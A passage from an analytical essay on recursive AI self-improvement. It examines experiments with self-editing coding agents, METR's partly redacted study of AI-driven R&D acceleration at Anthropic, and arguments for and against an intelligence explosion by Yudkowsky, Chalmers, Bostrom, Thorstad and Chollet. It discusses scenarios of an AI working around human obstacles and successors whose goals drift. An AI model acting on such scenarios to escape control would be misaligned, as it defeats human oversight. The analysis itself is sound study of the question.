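Even a clearly better result in a matched-start test does not show that progress will continue at the same rate. Suppose the old improver needs 1,000 hours of computing to raise a system from 50 to 60, and the new one needs only 600. If the new improver then needs 1,200 hours to go from 60 to 70, that step takes more computing than the previous one did with either improver. The gains premise depends on both how much better the improver becomes and how much harder the problems become.

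Sunehag, of Google DeepMind, proposes a criterion that covers both. *Recursive gain* is positive when a system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that achieves a bigger improvement with the same resources and information. In the example, the recursive gain is negative if the two 10-point steps are comparable, because the first took 1,000 hours and the second took 1,200. Sunehag uses "recursive self-improvement" only for a sequence in which such gains continue, with each system helping to produce the next. This is much narrower than Ord's usage, which includes processes in which improvement soon tapers off.

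The criterion is part of a broader theory of how much work a task takes. Sunehag uses *grasp* to mean the performance a system can reach on a task with different amounts of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. A chess master has a better grasp of a position than a beginner because the master sees at a glance what the beginner has to calculate. A system with poor grasp may still succeed through "grind", which means doing a lot of work. Recursive gain is an increase in a system's grasp of the task of improving itself.

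Progress can speed up even when recursive gain is negative. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 machine-days on 10 machines, or 100 days. The next takes 1,500 machine-days, but the developers now have 30 machines, so they finish in 50 days. Progress is twice as fast in calendar time, although the second improvement took 50% more machine time. Sunehag gives better knowledge sharing and more contributors as other possible reasons for such a speedup. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded 7.38 billion changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and some of that code becomes training data for new models.

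The result also depends on whether one counts human effort or computing. When agents take over coding and experiments, each improvement can take more computing and less human effort. If a shortage of human effort was limiting progress, progress will speed up. This is a great advantage for a company that has plenty of chips and too few researchers, but it is not evidence that the process could continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

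### Experiments with agents that revise themselves

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) identifies two software experiments as precedents for self-improving robots. One is STOP (Zelikman and others, 2023), in which a short program prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the version that scores highest on a test. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the short program its own source code to improve.

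With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver produced after a few rounds made larger improvements than the original when both started from the same programs, including on tasks not used to revise it. With the weaker GPT-3.5, further rounds made the improver worse. The language model never changed, so the experiment tested only how well a program could learn to use a fixed model. The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 suggests that a system needs a certain level of ability before revising its own improver helps, a threshold somewhat like von Neumann's critical size.

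The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) tested self-improvement in coding agents that could edit their own code. The system kept an archive of agents that later versions could build on. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores measure how well the agents code. Evidence that the agents also got better at making improvements comes from a second run, in which the original agent wrote all the changes and the system improved less.

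Both runs began with the same agent but soon diverged, so the two improvers were working on different agents. The final difference therefore reflects both the quality of the improver and the quality of the agents it was improving. The 80 rounds were also not 80 generations, because a new agent could descend from any agent in the archive. As in STOP, the underlying language model stayed the same, so the experiment revised a system within one level and cannot show whether gains continue into the next.

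The work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine showed that a coding score is also an unreliable substitute for testing the improver directly. Similarly, A-Evolve-Training produced a better model, but the leaderboard score doesn't show that the system had become better at post-training by the fourth round.

Some of the best evidence that newer AI models are better at making improvements comes from Anthropic's training-code test, in which the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold. Every model starts from the same code, so this is a matched-start test if the budgets were also equal. However, it covers only one narrow kind of improvement, and it doesn't measure how much earlier models helped to build later ones. People were still doing much of that work.

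#### Robots

In RoboCat, a robot policy that has adapted to a new task produces training data for the next general policy. Eureka uses the results of earlier training to rewrite the code that rewards a simulated robot. ENPIRE lets coding agents change the software that trains real robots. Luo and colleagues conclude that studies like these show better behavior, easier learning later on and better learning procedures, but that none has isolated a gain due to recursion.

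Luo and colleagues would require evidence for two links to show recursion. What a system retains from earlier repairs must improve its next revision, and the improver must use its gains to help produce its own next improvement. They propose a two-round experiment to test this, since a single round can show that an improver made something better, but not that the result made the next improvement better.

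Such experiments are hard to run on real robots. Each trial takes robot time and causes wear, someone may have to put the objects back, and restoring old software does not repair damaged hardware. A gain may also fail to lead to further gains, for many reasons. A robot might collect more examples of grasps it already makes well, or find a fix that stops working when it gets a new gripper. In earlier work that Luo and colleagues cite, adding data that robots had collected on their own often brought modest gains that leveled off, and sometimes made performance worse.

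The lack of matched-start tests is harder to excuse for software agents, which avoid most of these costs. AI companies could give two generations of models the same unfinished training recipe, the same chips and the same number of days, then compare the results on a test that neither had seen. Companies have good reason to keep the result secret, even though knowing it would be commercially useful to them.

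### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's investigation shows that an outsider can learn much more inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Over eleven weeks from August 12, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

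The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

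METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

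#### The missing evidence

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

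METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of AI models. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. When the report came out, Anthropic did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

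We still have some reason to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the report did not confirm what they already believed. An earlier disagreement with Anthropic also shows what the private evidence can add. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

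The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by then.

#### How much faster the researchers would have to work

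If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by considerably more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, explains that progress comes from both better software and more training compute. Suppose each had been adding one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds one, software has to add three to double the total from two units to four, so software progress must triple. If compute had been contributing only half as much as software, software progress would have to rise 2.5-fold.

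Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling research output takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase in output, which implies a labor speed-up of about 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra therefore guesses that the current labor speed-up is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

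Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is much more useful than having a team of ten. The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labor. The range is 4 to 9 if labor has half the weight, about 3 to 5 if it has two-thirds, and 8 to 27 if it has one-third. The agreement with the staff's figure also provides less support than it seems to, because METR had earlier found such self-reports unreliable. Kwa estimated from code output that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, which is consistent with any of these ranges.

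#### Whether the trend really changed

One objection is that METR may have mistaken a one-time jump for a lasting change of pace. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and one year a much larger model adds another 8 at once. Scores rise by 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual amount, but by 15 again the next year. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could make this objection, with Claude Mythos as the jump. The unreleased models count against it because they continue the steeper trend. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

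A mixture of the two explanations is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. On that account, progress still accelerated, but less of the acceleration needs to be attributed to AI.

A more serious doubt concerns the cause of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist raised it in a comment on the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because they were not good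 enough yet. Anthropic may therefore simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason the true acceleration could be smaller. Its position is compatible with part of the objection, since it accepts that other factors contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then, and METR's reasons on that point are redacted.

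The shape of the curve may not show whether a faster pace of progress comes from a new training method or from growing help from AI. A new training method would raise the pace once and leave it there. Growing help from AI could produce the same pattern instead of a continuing acceleration because, by Cotra's reasoning, AI has to help more and more just to hold the pace steady as ideas get harder to find. A pace that doubles and then stays constant therefore fits both explanations.

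#### The comparison with OpenAI

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's own figures are evidence against METR's conclusion. If AI were doubling progress at Anthropic, one would expect something similar at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had followed a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off.

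The figures suggest that tokens and code are poor measures of research, but they are weaker evidence about progress itself. OpenAI's researchers may have run out of chips for more experiments while agents helped them choose better ones, and a count of experiments would not show that improvement. If the number of useful experiments has also leveled off, however, the extra tokens are contributing very little and the work behind each advance is rising steeply, which would be "grind" in Sunehag's terms.

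### What one company's acceleration implies for the gains premise

METR's result is evidence for the gains premise. If each round of improvement had brought much less than the last, progress at Anthropic should have slowed, but on METR's measure it sped up. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, although the analysis behind this finding is mostly hidden. A year earlier, skeptics could simply point out that there was no acceleration, but now they have to explain it.

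However, the measure covers well-specified tasks, and AI systems score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks behind it. METR considers the measure's connection to broader real-world abilities uncertain. If AI helps most where results are easy to check, a score based on such tasks will rise faster than AI's general usefulness, and perhaps faster than its ability to do the parts of research that people still do.

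AI was also far from being able to improve itself without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training with full autonomy, though researchers described "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions soon. Even if AI tools had doubled the pace of people at Anthropic, those people could still have been essential to every new model.

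A doubled pace also does not mean that the process could sustain itself, since under Cunningham and colleagues' condition a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself could double the pace. Anthropic was getting more chips throughout the period, and METR ruled out only that training compute had started to grow faster. METR measured progress per year, not per unit of work, so its result is compatible with positive or negative recursive gain.

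A year is also a short time to observe a repeated process. If a cycle takes about half a year, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* assumes, only two have passed since October 2025. Anthropic could learn more by running a version of the matched-start test internally. It could randomly assign some teams to last year's models and others to the newest ones, give both groups the same projects and computing, and measure how far each gets. Repeating the trial with each new generation would show whether the advantage is growing, and how much of it disappears as the problems get harder.

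## Where the standard arguments run the three premises together

Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI have led many people to speculate about an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that they were confusing six things: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. The best-known arguments for and against an explosion also go from one claim of this kind to another. Some writers defend that step or openly set it aside, but others take it within a single sentence.

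### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts with an analogy to a nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that invests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent gets a return above or below one.

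How fast a process grows depends on the delay between steps as well as the return on each step. In the first artificial reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Without late neutrons, the same return would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve its own code would improve faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, if each step gave the same return.

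The argument for an explosion has five steps:

1. Evolution made our ancestors more intelligent, and the later gains did not take vastly longer than the earlier ones.
2. Evolution did not get better at this work along the way, but an AI that improves itself would.
3. Human minds are far from the best possible, so there is a lot of room above them.
4. An AI can make large gains with computing power that it already has or can quickly rent.
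5. Therefore an AI below some level of ability will stall, and an AI above it will improve faster and faster until it far surpasses people.

The claims about evolution and human minds support the gains premise. The claim about computing power covers much of the closure premise, and Yudkowsky openly lists it as an assumption of the scenario. One reason to expect an AI to prefer quick changes to its code is that a gain of 0.1% every hour compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year, which is more than an investment that brings a 100-fold gain over the same period.

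Yudkowsky deliberately leaves out stability. He asks how fast an AI could improve if it wanted to improve as fast as possible, and he treats keeping the AI's goals fixed as a separate design problem, solvable in principle but difficult in practice.

The step most open to doubt is the conclusion that an AI must either stall or explode. Suppose that ability equals $W^p$, where W is the total work that has gone into improving the system. Evolution did this work at a roughly steady rate. An AI would do it at a rate that depends on its own ability, so

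$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W^p$$

If p is 1, ability grows exponentially, and if p is larger, ability in the smooth model becomes infinite in a finite time. If p is 1/2, meaning that doubling ability takes four times as much total work, ability rises by the same amount every year forever, so the AI neither stalls nor explodes. Yudkowsky thinks the evolutionary record points to a p of 1 or somewhat more, but he concedes that the record is hard to quantify and that the curve for AI engineering is almost certainly different from the one for evolution.

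### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's argument so that opponents could say which part they reject:

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. They will use an extendible method, which is one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
3. So they will soon build a machine more intelligent than any person.
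4. A machine that is significantly more intelligent than its maker can design a machine significantly more intelligent than any its maker could design.
5. So each machine will produce a better one, unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation.
6. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

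Some methods of producing intelligence are not extendible. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method so that it produces geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same limitation, since a more exact copy would not be more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

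Chalmers's proportionality thesis, a version of the gains premise, is the claim that a more intelligent machine is a proportionately better designer. Chalmers lists ways it could fail. For example, gains could fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, so that total improvement levels off at about 21%. The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, and each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations are enough.

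Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His example is that Alan Turing was only relatively slightly better than the average person at designing things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It also isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and other people was small. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis as a reasonable guess about the first few generations.

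Closure is harder to find in this argument because it falls under the term "defeater". Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, and he concludes only that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters". An AI that could design its successor but had no chips to build it would therefore not refute the argument. Chalmers notes that one could equally treat a lack of resources as a lack of ability, which would then count against the step from one machine to the next.

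Chalmers also includes part of the stability premise among the defeaters. One defeater is that a machine may not be motivated to build a successor, and he considers motivation the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the growth of machine intelligence as a ratio, which Thorstad sets out as follows:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

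Optimization power is the amount of design work that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that work needed for one more unit of intelligence. The argument then runs:

1. As the system becomes more intelligent, it supplies more and more of the optimization power itself.
2. Recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent.
3. So intelligence grows at an increasing rate, and in the model it becomes infinite after 18 months.

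In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and is a thousand times its starting level just before month 18. These figures fit the equation

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI(1+I)$$

Here I is intelligence, which starts at 1. In the brackets, the 1 is the constant contribution of outside researchers, and the I is the system's own work. The I in front of the brackets comes from recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. The constant k is set so that outside researchers alone would double intelligence every 18 months.

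Changing only the assumption about recalcitrance gives very different results:

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | infinite | – |
| Stays constant | 3 | 7 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2.1 | 3.1 |

In all three versions, the system does more of its own design work as it improves, so automation alone does not produce the explosion. The explosion depends on the assumption that recalcitrance falls, and Bostrom needs evidence for that assumption.

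Bostrom appeals to the history of computing. If systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, then each additional unit of capacity has required less work than the last. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, and infers that the recalcitrance of hardware went up, because the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

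That inference depends on the unit. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold over the period. The last doubling therefore took 18 times the effort of the first but added about 1.5 million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's assumption would be nearly correct. Thorstad's more important objection is that hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent from 1972 to 2022, although the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold.

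Bostrom also gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance in the future, and Thorstad examines each one. Some are plausible but modest, such as training a system on the whole Library of Congress or running it on better hardware. Others are merely possible, such as a single insight that takes software to superintelligence.

The ratio does not require closure, since it includes a separate term for outside researchers, but it covers only design work, not factories or electricity. Bostrom treats goals in a separate argument. Part of that argument, as Yudkowsky summarizes it, is that most agents will avoid changing their code in ways that would alter their future preferences.

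### Patel's argument from automated research

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 from recent evidence:

1. AI has already made AI research much faster.
2. In mathematics, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.
3. AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best.
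4. So AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
5. Automated research will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.
6. So AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps by 2027.

The comparison with mathematics takes into account Ord's point that AI could prove theorems but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research, because mathematicians care about a conjecture largely for the ideas it may lead to, whereas an AI company mainly wants a recipe that works. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. If so, an AI may be able to make other discoveries by patiently combining known ideas.

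Patel's evidence includes Anthropic's report that in August Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Narayanan noticed that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalize but essential. If so, the share of tasks that AI leads could reach 100% while the closure premise stayed false.

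The steps up to AI that matches the best researchers concern closure, although they cover research but not the supply of chips. The claim that progress will be compressed into a single year concerns gains, and none of the six steps concerns goals.

### From full automation to rising returns

Full automation means AI does all the research work, while rising returns mean each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. Either can be true without the other. For example, fully automated research still slows down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers. Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *Lossy self-improvement*, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

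Patel expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. A constant sixfold speed-up would be enough for that, so Patel's conclusion doesn't require rising returns.

Even so, sixfold is a lot. By a rough estimate using Cotra's method for Anthropic, software would have to improve 11 times as fast if software and computing used to contribute equally and computing keeps its old pace. With labor and experiments weighted equally, that would take 121 times as much labor. AI could perhaps supply that, since companies can run many fast copies of a model, but the estimate doesn't account for copies duplicating each other's work.

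### From rising returns to a singularity

A singularity also requires the time for each cycle to shrink quickly enough, as Ord's theorem shows. In Bostrom's model, intelligence reaches infinity at month 18 because every tiny improvement takes effect immediately. If the system improves only once a month by the same equation, its intelligence is about 12 times the starting level at month 18 and about 490,000 times at month 24, which is finite but still alarming.

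Chalmers describes a process in which both speed and intelligence become infinite within four years, but adds that physics rules this out. In the rest of the paper, he uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of any size, with or without infinite values. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require infinite values either, and he treats the size of the return separately from the delay. The mistake is therefore less common in the original arguments than among readers who take the vertical line on a graph as a forecast.

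### From one ability to all of them

An AI that improves itself at programming might not improve at anything else. Chalmers addresses this problem by restating the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. The restated argument uses two abilities, G and H. Systems with more G can build systems with proportionately more G still. H is an ability people care about, such as the ability to do science. If high enough levels of G always bring any given level of H, then an explosion in G brings an explosion in H.

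This condition can fail even when the two abilities always rise together. Suppose G is programming ability, with the human level at 1, and the other ability, H, equals 2 − 1/G. Doubling G from 1 to 2 raises H from 1 to 1.5, and doubling G again raises H to 1.75, but H never reaches 2 however large G gets.

Chalmers also offers a weaker condition. A brilliant designer of AI systems doesn't have to be good at science, as long as it can build a system that is. Patel in effect argues for this version, granting that GPT-6 is a narrow system but noting that it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3, and that much of the improvement came from methods with wide uses. For example, researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models proved useful in many other fields. So an AI that was good only at machine learning research could still produce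 systems that are good at almost everything.

This is a serious defense of the step, but it is weak on training data. To train a system that is good at law or plumbing, a research AI needs examples of the work and a way to tell whether the result is right, and being good at machine learning provides neither. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts the step for another reason. Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs, which will make experiments much easier, but doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature.

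Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that can do all white-collar work. He then argues in a single sentence that the first will lead to the second, because the research AI will build better AIs.

Solving a hard problem can also be a poor sign of general ability. In the scenario in Yudkowsky's paper, an AI that has improved itself for some time becomes able to predict the shapes of proteins, and uses this to build molecular machines. AlphaFold, a specialized program that could not improve itself, later largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020.

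### From a better successor to one with the same goals

Chalmers suggests that if people value scientific progress, they should build AI that values it too. It would then be natural for that AI to build successors with the same value, and so on. This shows why an AI would want its successor to share its goals, but not that it would know how to make that happen. In Salib's example, an AI that values bending metal wants its successor to value it too, but training gives the successor a different goal.

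Yudkowsky separates the question of whether an AI would want to keep its goals from the question of whether anyone can build a self-improving AI whose goals are known to stay fixed. An AI that wants paper clips, for example, has reason to go on wanting them, but that doesn't show that anyone can build such an AI.

By November 2026, Christiano thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (interview in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put much of his hope in AIs finding a solution during the intelligence explosion. But the AIs looking for it would be successors that people had built without it, and people would have to rely on those AIs' goals being good enough in the meantime.

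In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed the likelihood of an intelligence explosion separately from how AIs would behave. They disagreed about how likely an explosion was before 2029. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

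Thorstad grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence and attacks the growth that is supposed to follow:

1. The singularity hypothesis predicts accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. This is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
3. Good ideas become harder to find.
4. A single bottleneck is enough to slow growth.
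5. Resources and the laws of physics limit growth.
6. Intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power.
7. The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom are too weak to overcome these doubts, so we should not place much confidence in the hypothesis.

Almost all of this concerns the gains premise, although the time needed to mine materials and build factories also bears on closure. None of it concerns stability. Thorstad's conclusion is about the burden of proof, and he does not claim that an explosion is impossible.

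#### Diminishing returns and acceleration

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. Per billion dollars of research spending, American drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI will not remove it.

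Research does have diminishing returns, but AI can still change how much work goes into it, because AI researchers in effect multiply when their software becomes more efficient. So progress in the standard growth model still accelerates as long as the effort needed for each doubling rises less than twofold from one doubling to the next. Thorstad's own example of chips is far below that limit, since an eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings is only about 14% per doubling. Thorstad also acknowledges that many models that predict an explosion already include diminishing returns.

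The chip industry has not grown explosively. People did most of the research, and better chips did not produce more researchers. Semiconductor plants also cost billions of dollars and take time to build. These are good reasons to doubt that AI could speed up chip production very quickly, but they concern closure, not ideas getting harder to find.

#### Computing power and intelligence

Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and others of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially.

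An obvious scale for chess is the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which grow exponentially when Elo ratings rise steadily. Yudkowsky also noted that chess programs had recently improved much faster than the hardware they ran on, so computing power was not the only source of progress. Neither side can settle the matter by choosing a scale, because the gains premise depends on how much a given improvement helps with the next round of AI research.

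#### A bottleneck and a halt

Thorstad writes in the section on bottlenecks that one bottleneck is enough to "slow" growth, but writes in the summary that a single bottleneck is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". These claims are compatible if an explosion means accelerating growth, because growth can continue without accelerating. But the second claim is still too strong, because a bottleneck may slow growth without ending its acceleration, or may begin to matter only after machines have far surpassed people.

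Thorstad's example, from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, applies Amdahl's law to an algorithm in which a tenth of the work stays at the old speed. A research program with this limit could still become almost ten times as fast.

Yudkowsky uses "bottleneck" differently, for an AI that stops improving unless it gets outside help. He also points out that a pile of uranium does not resist when someone inserts a rod to slow the reaction, whereas an intelligent agent looks for a way around an obstacle. The agent may not find one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument that a shortage of computing for experiments creates a bottleneck suggestive, but the evidence for it shaky. It also describes plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome the bottleneck.

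Thorstad's remaining point is that the case for an explosion needs evidence that rapid growth would last, and none of the arguments fully provides it. However, the hypothesis Thorstad rejects is demanding. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which Thorstad considers too slow to count. If it doubled every month, it would grow a thousandfold in ten months without any rise in the percentage growth rate.

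### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argued against an explosion in the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Part of Chollet's own summary appears in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence always belongs to a situation. A brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture.
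2. Most human intelligence is outside the brain, in civilization.
3. At present our surroundings limit our intelligence more than our brains do.
4. So a better brain would not by itself lead to an explosion.
5. Civilization already improves its own intelligence, and it does so at a roughly linear pace.
6. So AI will continue this linear progress.

Chollet denies both closure and gains. He argues against closure by claiming that a system needs things from its surroundings, and against gains by claiming that improvement proceeds at a linear pace, a claim Mind Matters (2018) also reports. His argument does not involve goals.

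If surroundings limit what a brain can achieve, an isolated AI would not get far, but an AI with access to laboratories, libraries and the internet might get further. Chollet also writes in his summary that the environment is "currently" the limit, and AI systems could help to change that environment by building better tools and running more experiments.

The comparison with science is stronger, since science does use its own products, such as computers and microscopes, and has not exploded. Yudkowsky responded directly in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he had already answered this point in the 2013 paper. He argued that farming, science and computers all brought gains without letting people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way they think, whereas an AI could use its gains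 to make those kinds of changes to itself. This answer shows that the history of science is a poor guide to what AI would do, but it doesn't establish that the returns would be high.

Chollet also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, no method beats any other, so no intelligence can be perfectly general. But nearly all of those problems are random, with no pattern for any method to exploit. People are far better engineers than chimpanzees because real problems have patterns, and an AI could surpass people in the same way.

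### From a computability limit to a practical one

The objection from "no free lunch" has the same form as several arguments from computability. Each starts from a theorem that machines can't do one thing and concludes that they can't do another, more important thing. Selmer Bringsjord, for example, counted a machine as self-improving only if it could move itself into a class of machines more powerful than any ordinary computer. Lu's simulation theorem confirms that no program can do this by rewriting itself, so self-improvement is impossible under Bringsjord's definition.

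Yudkowsky replies that a definition can't change what happens. If a program works on its own code for a week and then invents a powerful new technology, but hasn't improved itself according to the definition, then the definition is wrong for this purpose. Anyone who uses such a theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion has to show that a machine can't make useful inventions without doing what the theorem rules out, and Yudkowsky thinks it plainly can.

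### Two meanings of "closed" and of "stable"

Some of these mistakes are easy to make because two debates use the same word. When Narayanan writes of a "closed-loop" process of self-improvement, the worry is about one that runs without enough human involvement. In physics and information theory, a closed system is one that is cut off from its surroundings. Mixing the two produces an argument like this:

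1. An AI that carries out all of its own improvement is a closed loop.
2. A closed system gets no new information from outside.
3. So such an AI can never learn anything about the world that its data did not already contain.

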